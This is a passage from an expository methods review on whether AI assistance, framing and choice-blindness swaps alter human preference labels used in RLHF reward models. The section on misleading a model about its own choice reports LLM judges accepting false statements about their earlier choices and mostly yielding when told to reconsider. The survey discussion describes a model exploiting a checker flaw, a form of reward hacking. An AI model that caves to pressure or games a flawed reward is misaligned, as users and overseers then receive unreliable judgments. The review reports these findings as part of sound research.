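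The table shows how often labels matched each rule in the control group and in the group the researchers tried to shift toward that rule.

| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return (control → shifted) | Match with regret (control → shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the computed quantities | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Train people to use the rule | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
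| Train people, then use a different game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Reword the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Displaying the quantities adds information. Labelers had learned the point values and could in principle have worked out the totals, but doing so for every clip would have taken considerable effort. The large effect could reflect better-informed judgments, or labelers may have assumed they were meant to use the displayed numbers, although nobody told them to.

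The training added instructions as well as information. People practiced the rule with feedback, and the final question was which path had the higher value of the taught quantity. Average agreement with the rule was 4.2 on a seven-point scale in the group taught partial return and 6.3 in the group taught regret, yet about three-quarters of labels in both groups matched the taught rule. Many labelers may therefore have been following a rule they only partly accepted, which is closer to compliance than to a new preference.

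The researchers also considered whether the training had simply helped people understand the game better. If it had, the trained groups' labels should have fitted both rules better. Instead, the labels of people trained in partial return fitted regret worse than the control group's did.

Only the last intervention left the clips and the available facts unchanged. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes increased the match with partial return by 10 points, but asking about decision-making made no significant difference.

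This is weaker evidence of construction than it may seem, because the questions have different meanings. Someone can think that one path has better immediate outcomes and still prefer the other without contradiction. The researchers aimed to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. Similarly, asking which job reply would be more useful this month might lead more labelers to choose the blunt reply without changing anyone's view of which is better overall. To check whether those views had changed, researchers could ask everyone the original question afterward. If labelers who were first asked about usefulness this month were more likely than the others to call the blunt reply better overall, the rewording would have influenced more than their reading of the question.

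The results are also less certain than the number of labels suggests. The significance tests treated each label as independent, but nine people provided the 437 labels in the immediate-outcomes group. If the correlation between labels from the same person is just 0.05, those 437 labels provide about as much information as 130 independent ones, and the 10-point difference would probably not be significant.

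Exclusions add to the uncertainty. After the task, the researchers excluded and replaced people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. They excluded 33 of 60 people in the rewording experiment. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 in the control group but only 1 of 11 in the group trained in regret. The training may have helped people pass the comprehension test, in which case the remaining members of the two groups were not comparable.

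### Beliefs about the system in training

Labelers' beliefs about the system that will learn from their labels can matter too. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Before the task, a third of participants watched the car drive well, a third watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Participants read in the instructions that the labels would help improve the car.

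Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the final analysis included 46 in each group. Those who saw the crash favored cautious driving more than those who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. If there were no ties, this would mean that a random person from the crash group favored caution more than a random person from the other group about 66% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from people who watched no video, so a study with only one of the videos would probably have missed the effect.

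Responding to the video could be sensible, because a fast maneuver that works in one clip is a dangerous example for a car that can't reliably repeat it. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labelers about a system's known limitations for this reason. Someone judging the job replies might likewise know that the chatbot often gets employment law wrong. They could choose the warm reply to avoid teaching the chatbot to give confident legal warnings, even though this warning is correct.

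The clips stayed the same, but the groups had different information about the car, so the experiment doesn't isolate a framing effect. Alternatively, the crash may have made safety seem more important without changing anyone's opinion of this car, which would be closer to construction. Showing a crash by an unrelated car could help distinguish these explanations. If it had the same effect, the prominence of safety would be the more likely cause. A new experiment should also include all the answers, because Dandekar and colleagues analyzed only those that people gave with extremely high confidence, and the videos could have affected which answers people were that confident about.

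### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants who watch a car crash and then choose between fast and cautious driving may guess what the study is about. Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants change their answers to suit that guess. A labeler who sees the plan in bold could likewise assume the researchers want them to choose the blunt reply.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, developed a way to put an upper limit on how much of a result such guesses could explain. They tell some participants that they expect higher responses than normal and others that they expect lower ones. If these hints are stronger than any the study gives by accident, and participants shift their answers in the direction of the hint, the answers they would give without any demand effect must lie between those of the two groups.

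Suppose researchers apply this to the order of the assistant's comment and find these shares choosing the blunt reply:

| What the researchers say they expect | Plan first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| More choices of the blunt reply | 64% | 49% |
| Nothing | 60% | 45% |
| Fewer choices of the blunt reply | 57% | 42% |

The ordinary estimate of the framing effect is 60 − 45 = 15 points. The smallest effect compatible with the hints is 57 − 49 = 8 points, and the largest is 64 − 42 = 22 points. Demand effects could therefore explain some, but not all, of the 15 points.

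The 7-point gap within each column is realistic. Across 11 tasks and about 19,000 participants, de Quidt and colleagues found that responses to these hints differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, which is about 6.5 points for a choice that splits people evenly. When they used a stronger message, which began "You will do us a favor if", the average difference rose to 0.6 standard deviations, or about 30 points. Gaps of that size would widen the range in the example to between −15 and 45 points, which is too wide to show whether the order had any effect.

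On average, people complied with the hints, although their response to the weaker ones was not statistically significant in most tasks. De Quidt and colleagues believe the weaker hints are strong enough for most studies, but that is a matter of judgment. Their tasks were mainly economic games and choices about money, risk and effort. Labelers who depend on a company for future work may respond more strongly to what they think it wants. The hints also concern only the researchers' wishes, so they don't measure how far labelers go along with the assistant for reasons other than pleasing the researchers.

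The coin-flip announcement complicates matters because it draws attention to the framing. Researchers who show both frames to the same people usually hide the connection with a delay or unrelated questions. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago write in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs* that these researchers assume participants who discover the purpose will make their answers consistent. Participants may do this less often than researchers fear. McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. After seeing the two descriptions side by side and learning that only the wording differed, just 15% of participants changed any rating. Those who had given different ratings considered this slightly reasonable, perhaps because they inferred something about the beef from the wording.

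### A new preference or none at all

Even if researchers could rule out leakage and demand effects, a framing effect would not prove that labelers had constructed a preference. A labeler with a non-attitude might pick whichever reply the comment makes easier to justify, and so give the same label as one who came to value planning because of the comment.

McKenzie and colleagues explain why many people lack a definite preference between two options. One reason is that their values are imprecise. For example, a labeler might value one extra point of planning at between two and three extra points of warmth. They would choose the planning over one point of warmth and give it up for four, but have no definite preference between it and two and a half. Another reason is conflict, as when someone believes a reply should both comfort people and give them a plan, but has no rule for when these aims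 compete. In either case, choosing differently under different frames doesn't mean either choice was a mistake.

Lacking a definite preference differs from being indifferent. If a labeler values the two replies equally, any small improvement to the warm one should make them choose it. A labeler without a definite preference may remain undecided after the same improvement. Researchers could test for exact indifference by correcting a small spelling mistake in the warm reply. But if the labeler still chooses the blunt reply, the test doesn't show whether they constructed a preference or lack one.

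Letting labelers answer "no preference" is a simple first step. If the framing effect then nearly disappears, it probably came mostly from people who had no preference. If it persists, the case for preference construction is stronger but not complete, because access to AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know.

The most useful additional measure is a second judgment under the opposite frame. Suppose 60% of labelers choose the blunt reply when the plan comes first and 45% when the questions come first. If everyone later judges the pair again with the questions first, labelers without a preference should follow the new frame, while those who have formed a lasting one should keep their original choice.

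| First frame | First judgment | Second judgment, if nobody formed a preference | Second judgment, if the new preferences last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| Questions first | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The second group sees the same frame twice, so its results also show how often labelers change their answers for no apparent reason. The comparison of similar prompts in PluriHarms lacked this baseline.

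As in any retest, a preference may fade before a late second judgment, and labelers asked again early may only repeat an answer they remember. Showing them new pairs of replies, again with one offering planning and the other comfort, reduces the memory problem, because someone who has come to value planning should still favor the reply that offers it.

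## Would anyone notice if a recorded preference had been swapped?

Asking labelers to judge a pair again shows whether they repeat their answer. A harsher test is to tell them, falsely, that they gave the opposite answer. Suppose a labeler chooses the warm job reply, and the next page shows the blunt reply as their choice and asks why it is better. We would expect someone with a clear preference to object. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a swap.

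### Explaining a choice they never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) introduced the method, which uses a card trick, in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but for three pairs secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

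People objected immediately to only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). The figure rose to at most 26% when it included people who said afterward that they had noticed something. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps, but swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to detect than swaps between similar ones. When explaining their choice, some people cited features that only the swapped-in face had. Others gave reasons that fit only the face they had originally chosen. For example, someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

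Someone can miss a swap without their preference changing. To test for a change, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, had 40 people choose between the same pairs a second time. People repeated their original choice for 93% of comparable pairs without a swap, but for 57% of pairs with one. The experimenters decided which choices to reverse, so this result avoids the artifact that Chen and Risen found in earlier research on choice. The 57% includes swaps that people noticed. The figure for unnoticed swaps was 44%, but people with weak preferences may be more likely to miss a swap, so the comparison using all swaps is fairer.

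Part of this effect may come from looking at the rejected face for longer. In a second experiment, swaps reduced repeated choices by 22 percentage points. Other participants looked at the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it, and repeated their choice 10 points less often than when they looked at the chosen face. The 12-point difference between these two effects has a standard error of about 10 points, even if every trial is treated as independent.

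The change may also be temporary. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) ran a computerized version in Singapore, described in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. The 32 participants typed their reasons and objected to 17% of swaps. The table covers the 25 who rated the faces again about two weeks later. It shows, in standard deviations, how much more attractive they rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected.

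| After choosing | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no reasons | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their actual choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the first day, explaining a choice strengthened the preference for whichever face people thought they had chosen. The differences had disappeared two weeks later, but Taya and colleagues had told everyone about the swaps at the end of the first day, so the change may have faded by itself or people may have corrected for it.

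### Fifty labelers and 200 swaps

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to preference labeling. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic. After each of ten choices, a new page showed one response, presented it as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify the choice in writing. On four of those pages, the response shown was the one they had rejected. The pages didn't label the response A or B or show the other response.

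Labelers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 labelers never objected. Wu then used language models to match each justification to one of the two responses, without telling the models which labelers had objected, and checked the classifications manually.

| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the displayed response is the wrong one | 18 | 9% |
| Matches the response the labeler had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
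| Matches the swapped response on display | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

One labeler had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The next page showed a different response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the labeler praised it as specific and accurate. But only 21% of justifications clearly endorsed the swapped response in this way. A larger share described the merits of the original choice. Those labelers may have remembered their reasons and typed them without rereading the page, or they may have noticed the swap and ignored it.

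### What does a missed swap show?

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) argues that people often notice a swap but say nothing, which the paper calls covert detection. The researchers ran two computerized experiments with eight swaps per person, then told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs.

| Material | People | Swaps reported at the time | Unreported swaps identified afterward | Other pairs wrongly identified |
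|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color photographs | 41 | 56% | 83% | 3% |
| Black-and-white faces | 23 | 60% | 29% | 9% |

Participants' pupils also dilated more after swaps than after correct outcomes, even when the participants reported nothing. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swapped photograph, nine said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key.

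These results are strong evidence that people sometimes notice a swap without saying so, but the 83% may be too high. Someone who has just learned about the swaps could look at a pair, see which photograph they prefer, remember explaining the other one, and infer a swap. Covert detection also doesn't easily explain why people in the earlier face experiment later chose the face they had rejected. Grassi and colleagues suggest that unsure participants knowingly changed their minds. If so, those participants did form a new preference, but they were aware of the change.

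The two studies also define detection differently. Grassi and colleagues counted an explanation that clearly described the original choice as a detected swap, whereas Wu counted it as a missed one. Under Grassi's rule, labelers in Wu's experiment may have detected up to 87 of 200 swaps, or 43.5%.

Weak preferences probably explain some of the rest. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people reported more swaps when they were more confident in their choice. Wu's labelers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close or that some labelers weren't reading carefully. Memory matters too, since people identified far more swapped photographs than swapped faces afterward. However, another study is titled *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. Politeness may also keep people from reporting swaps. Wu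 recruited only people with an approval rating of at least 95% on the platform, and workers who depend on such ratings may hesitate to complain about a page that looks faulty.

Wu argues that covert detection makes no practical difference, because a labeler who notices a swap but doesn't object leaves the same corrupted label in the dataset. That would be true if a platform had stored the wrong answer, but in the experiment the swap came after the labeler had chosen, so the original label would still have been correct. The share of swaps that passed without objection, 91%, therefore doesn't estimate how many preference labels are wrong. It also can't show whether assistance constructs preferences, because nobody in the experiment had an assistant.

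The later change in people's choices is more relevant to preference construction. People saw the same two faces with or without a swap, but a swap changed both which face they believed they had chosen and which they looked at for longer. Even if the belief caused the change, it may have done so by serving as evidence of what they liked. Johansson and colleagues favor the explanation that people infer what they like partly from what they think they have done. A labeler who trusts the record of their own choice might reasonably conclude that they had a good reason for it.

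### Misleading a model about its own choice

Some developers use language models as judges instead of people, so Wu also tested 15 models on 200 pairs of responses each. The model chose a response from each pair and explained why. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model it had preferred the other response and asked what made that one stronger.

Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. But the models could detect the error by rereading their first answer, which was still in the conversation. When Wu asked for a first choice without reasons, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three others also became significantly more likely to accept the false statement, one became less likely, and six still almost never accepted it. Labelers in the human experiment couldn't look back at their choice, so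 the rates for people and models aren't comparable.

In another condition, the message described the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the 13 models that Wu tested properly in this condition, the median acceptance rate was 91%. Wu attributes this to compliance. The models may instead have treated the user's opinion as evidence about which response was better, which isn't unreasonable on a matter of taste. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

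### Training reward models on flipped labels

Wu's third experiment tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu flipped the winner in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher reward. The reward margin is the average difference between the two rewards. According to curves fitted to the results, the margin halved when 16% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell much more slowly:

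| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the model trained on original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The formula that links choices to rewards explains much of this difference. If a share p of labelers prefers a response and researchers flip a random share s of labels, the recorded share is:

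p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s = s + (1 − 2s)p

If fewer than half of the labels are swapped, the response that most people prefer still wins most of the recorded choices, so the ranking stays the same but the gap in rewards shrinks. For a response that 90% prefer, the gap should fall from 2.2 to 1.1 when 19% of labels are swapped, which is close to the figure for DeBERTa. Gemma's gap shrank less than the formula predicts, perhaps because the model didn't fit the labels exactly in one pass through the data.

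A smaller margin therefore doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking. To measure the practical damage, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the response that each DeBERTa or Gemma model trained on flipped labels scored highest, and rescored those selections with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selecting responses this way shrank as more labels were flipped, and disappeared at 50%. Wu warns that ordinary accuracy checks would miss such damage. That is a fair concern at 10%, but at 50% the labels contain no information and accuracy falls to chance, which any check would reveal. The top scores from the models trained on flipped labels also rose when there were more responses to choose from, which is expected because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two, even when the scores are meaningless.

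### Why an assistant's influence is different

Random flips are a poor stand-in for the influence of an assistant, which pushes labels in a consistent direction. Suppose 70% of unassisted labelers prefer the warm job reply, and something changes 25% of all labels:

| What changes the labels | Share choosing the warm reply | Reward gap in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 0.85 |
| Random flips | 60% | 0.41 |
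| An assistant that moves labelers only toward the blunt reply | 45% | −0.20 |

Only the assistant reverses the ranking. Collecting more labels would make the recorded share more precise in every row but wouldn't undo the reversal.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* concerns labelers under stress, but its algebra also applies here. If assistance shifts choices by δ and appears on a fraction f of labels, the recorded share shifts by fδ. For example, a 20-point shift on half the labels turns a 50–50 split into 60–40 and creates a reward gap of 0.41. In an idealized model of training, this gap multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving the favored response by e^(0.41/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. With λ = 0.2, the odds rise almost eightfold.

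A reward model can also learn a feature shared by the responses the assistant favors, such as numbered steps, and apply that preference to new prompts, whereas random flips have no shared feature to learn. If the people who labeled the test set used the same assistant, learning this preference might even improve the reward model's accuracy on that set.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reaches a similar conclusion about the automatic checkers that some developers use to reward correct answers. It found that the structure of errors mattered more than their rate. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions reduced a model's mathematics score only from 76% to 72%. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 86% to below 1%, because the model learned to exploit the error.

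Systematic errors aren't always worse, though. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that systematic shifts in ratings barely affected reward models' accuracy, perhaps because a small shift along a scale seldom changes which response is preferred.

Wu also tested more structured errors by flipping the 30% of training pairs with the smallest reward margins. DeBERTa then ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, compared with 20% after the same number of random flips and 23% after flipping the pairs with the largest margins. The result for close pairs is worrying because an assistant probably influences those most. But reversing every close label is more extreme than anything an assistant is likely to do, and it doesn't favor a particular kind of response. A more realistic experiment would train one reward model on labels from people whose assistant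 favored blunt replies and another on labels from people whose assistant favored warm ones, then compare the models' rewards on new pairs.

### Swapping assisted labels

To adapt choice blindness to assisted labeling, researchers could compare how often labelers object to swaps on pairs they judged with and without an assistant. If labelers object less after assistance, they may hold those preferences less firmly, or they may remember less because the assistant did some of the reading for them.

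Each labeler should face only one swap, because people who catch one become more likely to catch others. Researchers should decide at random whether that swap occurs with or without assistance. The justification page also has to hide the assistant's comment, or labelers could spot the swap by comparing the comment with the response they are asked to justify. If labelers objected to 9% of unassisted swaps, researchers would need about 480 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4.5% with assistance. Displaying both responses with the supposed choice highlighted would probably make swaps easier to notice, leaving more room for a difference between the groups. It would also be closer to professional labeling platforms, which often keep both responses on the screen.

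Later choices would be more informative than objections, because they don't depend on whether people speak up. Researchers could ask everyone to judge the pair again without assistance. These invented results show the comparison:

| First judgment | Same choice again, no swap | Same choice again, after a swap | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 82% | 62% | 20 points |
| Assisted | 78% | 48% | 30 points |

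The column without swaps accounts for ordinary retest noise and for any influence of the assistant that fades once the assistant is gone. The extra 10 points would suggest that a false record overwrites assisted preferences more easily than unassisted ones. Detecting that difference would take about 630 labelers in each of the four groups. The analysis should include all labelers, whether or not they followed the assistant, because those who did may have had weaker preferences from the start.

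Even a clear difference in how often assisted and unassisted labelers notice swaps wouldn't show that the assistant had constructed preferences. Labelers who merely went along with the assistant and labelers who never had a preference might both accept a swap easily, while someone who formed a firm preference because of the assistant might object as strongly as anyone. Researchers would still need to vary which response the assistant favors.

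All of these experiments deceive people, so researchers have to explain the deception afterward. Wu gave participants a written explanation before they could finish, paid them regardless and let them withdraw their data, which nobody did. Debriefing is especially important here because a swap can change what someone prefers. Researchers should tell labelers which pair was swapped, restore their original answer and assure them that missing the swap won't affect their pay or future work. They should also exclude labels given after a swap from any training data.

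Debriefing conflicts with a delayed retest, as the experiment in Singapore illustrates. Telling people about the swap immediately may remove the effect under study, while waiting two weeks leaves them with a false belief about their own choice. Researchers can avoid this problem by skipping the swap, showing labelers both responses later and asking which one they chose. This measures only whether labelers remember their choice, but it requires no deception.

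## What would one study combining these designs look like?

One study can make most of these comparisons with the same labelers. No team has run the protocol proposed below, but its main parts come from existing studies: Schroeder and colleagues' unassisted control group, Jain and colleagues' evidence without a verdict, and Wang and Baiocchi's comparison of people who have just lost an assistant with people who never had one.

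### Four groups and three sessions

One group of labelers never has an assistant. The other three see comments that present the same facts in different ways. For the job replies, every comment includes the official rule on unemployment benefits and points out that only the blunt reply has a plan and only the warm reply asks questions. The neutral comment lists these facts in a plain table. The comment framed for the blunt reply opens with the plan and puts it in bold, and the comment framed for the warm reply does the same with the questions. No comment recommends a label. Before the study starts, outside readers should check each comment for hints of the assistant's opinion.

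Labelers judge three types of reply pairs. In value-laden pairs, which resemble the job replies, reply A is always more practical and reply B more comforting, so a labeler who comes to value practicality can apply that preference to new pairs. In factual pairs, the replies disagree about something researchers can check. In clear-quality pairs, one reply is plainly worse, for example because it ignores half the question.

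| Items per labeler | Session 1: no comments | Session 2: comments for three groups | Session 3: no comments, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden, judged in every session | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Value-laden, first judged in session 2 | – | 10 | 10 |
| Value-laden, new in session 3 | – | – | 10 |
| Factual | – | 10 | – |
| Clear-quality | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The never-assisted group completes all three sessions without comments, which shows how much labels change through practice or the passage of time. In Jain and colleagues' study, for example, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last waves.

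Researchers randomize at several levels:

- **Labelers.** Each person's group is drawn after session 1, so nobody can drop out of that session because of the group they are in.
- **Pairs.** Each labeler receives 40 value-laden pairs from a pool of 200 on which unassisted people divide fairly evenly. Chance decides which of the 40 appear in which sessions.
- **Screens.** The order of the pairs and the reply on the left are drawn afresh in each session.
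- **Frames on the other items.** For factual and clear-quality pairs, the two framed groups see comments that favor the wrong or worse reply half the time. These pairs come at the end of session 2, so that misleading comments don't reduce trust in the assistant while people judge the value-laden pairs.

The large pool matters because some pairs are easier to frame than others. If steering varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points, a study of 20 pairs has a standard error of at least 3.4 points, however many people it recruits. With 200 pairs, this part of the error falls to 1.1 points.

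### The statistical model

Simple tests of group percentages treat every label as independent. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a comparison of video labeling with and without AI-generated labels, reports such tests only as descriptive checks, because they don't fully account for repeated measurements from the same people and videos. A mixed-effects logistic model can account for them. Researchers would fit it to the value-laden pairs separately in each session, where P is the probability that labeler i chooses reply A from pair j:

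log(P / (1 − P)) = m + e·E_i + f·F_i + u_i + v_j + w_j·F_i

E_i is 1 for anyone in the three groups with comments and 0 for the never-assisted group. F_i is 1 for the group whose comments favor A, −1 for the group whose comments favor B, and 0 for everyone else. The model estimates an overall tendency to choose A (m), the effect of seeing the facts (e), and the effect of the frame (f). The last three terms are random effects for the labeler's own leaning toward practical replies (u_i), the pair's pull toward A (v_j), and how far the frame's effect on that pair differs from its average effect (w_j).

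If a labeler would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option in a pair, an f of 0.5 means a 62% chance of choosing A with one frame and 38% with the other, so the frame shifts the choice by about 24 percentage points. In session 1, e and f should both be close to zero because nobody has seen a comment yet. The model should let the spread of u_i differ between groups, since people respond differently to assistance, as they did in *Bias in the Loop*.

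Researchers would then estimate these contrasts:

- **Steering** is the difference between the two framed groups' choices in session 2.
- **Persistence** is the same difference in session 3, calculated separately for old and new pairs.
- **Lasting change** compares how often people in the neutral and never-assisted groups give a different label in session 3 than in session 1.
- **Accuracy** uses a version of the model in which the outcome is a correct answer to a factual item. It compares neutral comments with no comments, and with comments framed for the wrong reply.

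The study needs to fix the scale for these contrasts in advance. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* warns that different measures of the same yes-or-no outcome can lead to very different conclusions about whether an effect varies. Suppose a frame moves choices from 50% to 60% on value-laden pairs and from 85% to 90% on clear-quality pairs. In percentage points, the effect is twice as large on value-laden pairs. As an odds ratio, it is slightly larger on clear-quality pairs (1.59 compared with 1.50). Percentage points are easier to connect to the shares that a reward model learns from.

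### Decision rules

A nonsignificant result should not count as evidence of no effect. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with a survey of 453 people who answered two versions of a question about welfare spending. The standard test found no significant carryover. Liu and Zhang then simulated carryover by subtracting 0.20 points from one group's second answers, a shift about 70% as large as the wording effect, and the test still wasn't significant. They recommend justifying assumptions beforehand and reporting how badly an assumption would have to fail to overturn the result.

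The protocol therefore needs a margin below which an effect is too small to matter. Ten percentage points is a reasonable choice for steering. If opposite frames produced shares of 55% and 45%, reward models trained on the two sets of labels would differ by 0.40 in the reward gap they assign between the replies. An effect counts as *negligible* if its whole 95% confidence interval lies between −10 and 10 points. Otherwise, it counts as *present* if the whole interval is above zero and *unresolved* if it isn't.

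| Verdict | Value-laden pairs | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly informed change | Lasting change present with neutral comments; steering negligible | Neutral comments raise accuracy |
| Mostly compliance | Steering present; persistence negligible on old and new pairs | Steering present on clear-quality pairs |
| Mostly construction | Steering present; persistence present on old and new pairs | Steering negligible on clear-quality pairs |
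| No verdict | Any other pattern | Any other pattern |

The clear-quality pairs help identify compliance. If a labeler prefers a reply that ignores half the question only when the assistant favors it, they are probably going along with the assistant or hardly reading.

Requiring several results guards against a chance finding but makes a verdict harder to reach. If a verdict depends on three independent results and the study has an 80% chance of obtaining each, it has only a 51% chance of obtaining all three.

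### How many labelers?

Suppose 18% of never-assisted labels differ between sessions 1 and 3, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 25% in the neutral group. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number of independent labels per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.18 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.25 − 0.18)² ≈ 536

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets measures the random variation in the two groups, and the denominator is the square of the difference.

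But labels from one person aren't independent, because some people change their answers more than others. Multiplying by the design effect corrects for this. With 20 labels per person and a within-person correlation of 0.05, it is:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

The study therefore needs 536 × 1.95 ≈ 1,045 labels per group, or about 53 people who each judge 20 pairs. If each person judged 40 pairs, it would still need 40 people per group, because each additional label from the same person adds less information. If the correlation were 0.10, the study would need 78 people per group who each judge 20 pairs.

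The 18% may be optimistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The 59% is more relevant here because this protocol uses close pairs. Some of the changed answers may have moved only to "about the same", and 75 comparisons give a rough estimate.

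More noise also makes a real change harder to detect. Under the error formula for retests, a rise in disagreement from 18% to 25% means that 10.9% of preferences changed. If the baseline were 32%, the same amount of change would raise disagreement only to 36%. Detecting this smaller rise would take about 221 people per group instead of 53, so a small pilot to measure retest disagreement is worth running.

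Testing whether an effect *differs* between conditions takes even more people. *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain*, a reanalysis of a medical trial, repeats the usual estimate that detecting such an interaction takes about four times the sample needed for a main effect of the same size. This estimate assumes two subgroups of equal size, such as AI enthusiasts and skeptics in a study of steering. If the interaction is half the size of the main effect, the sample has to be 16 times as large. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* points out that the original sample is generally enough if the interaction is twice the size of the main effect. Comparing two types of item takes fewer people because every labeler judges both types. With equal numbers of each type, the study needs about twice as many people to detect a difference as large as the main effect.

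### Four hypothetical results

The results below are invented. They assume 53 people per group, and all figures are in percentage points with approximate 95% margins of error.

| Contrast | Mostly informed change | Mostly compliance | Mostly construction | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (±6) | 2 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Persistence on old pairs (±6) | 1 | 2 | 16 | 15 |
| Persistence on new pairs (±7) | 0 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
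| Steering on clear-quality pairs (±5) | 1 | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| Lasting change with neutral comments (±5) | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Accuracy gained with neutral comments (±7) | 14 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy lost when the frame favors the wrong reply (±7) | 1 | 21 | 9 | 8 |

In the first column, labelers who saw the facts gave different labels and kept them a week later, but the frame made little difference. The interval for steering runs from −4 to 8, so steering counts as negligible under the rules. Better accuracy on factual items supports the view that labelers learned from the comments. The pattern would also fit revelation, and a quiz on the benefits rule could help distinguish the two explanations. If the new labels came mainly from people who hadn't known the rule, informed change would be the better explanation.

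The second column shows the same steering as the third, but the steering disappears once the comments are gone. A preference that lasted less than a week would also disappear, but it wouldn't explain why the frame moved choices by 17 points when one reply was plainly worse. These labelers also lost 21 points of accuracy when the frame favored the wrong reply, even though they had the same evidence as the neutral group.

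In the third column, two-thirds of the steering remains on old pairs, and half extends to pairs labelers had never seen. The frame had little effect on clear-quality pairs, so labelers weren't accepting whatever the assistant favored. But they lost 9 points of accuracy on factual items, so some of the 24 points in session 2 may have been simple deference, which is why the verdict is "mostly" construction.

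In the last column, the frame's influence persists on old pairs but not on new ones. Labelers may have formed preferences specific to each case, or they may have repeated their session 2 answers. The rules don't distinguish between these explanations, and recruiting more people wouldn't help because both predict the same result. A follow-up study could have labelers read the framed comments in session 2 without recording a label. If the difference on old pairs remained, repetition couldn't explain it, because they would have no assisted answer to repeat.

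### What the baseline question changes

Session 1 is needed to measure lasting change, but asking people for a label can affect them. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* calls this measurement reactivity and describes the effects on behavior as typically small but variable. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found that asking people whether they intended or expected to do something made them slightly more likely to do it (an effect of 0.24 standard deviations). A later review, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found smaller effects of 0.14 among students and 0.05 among other people.

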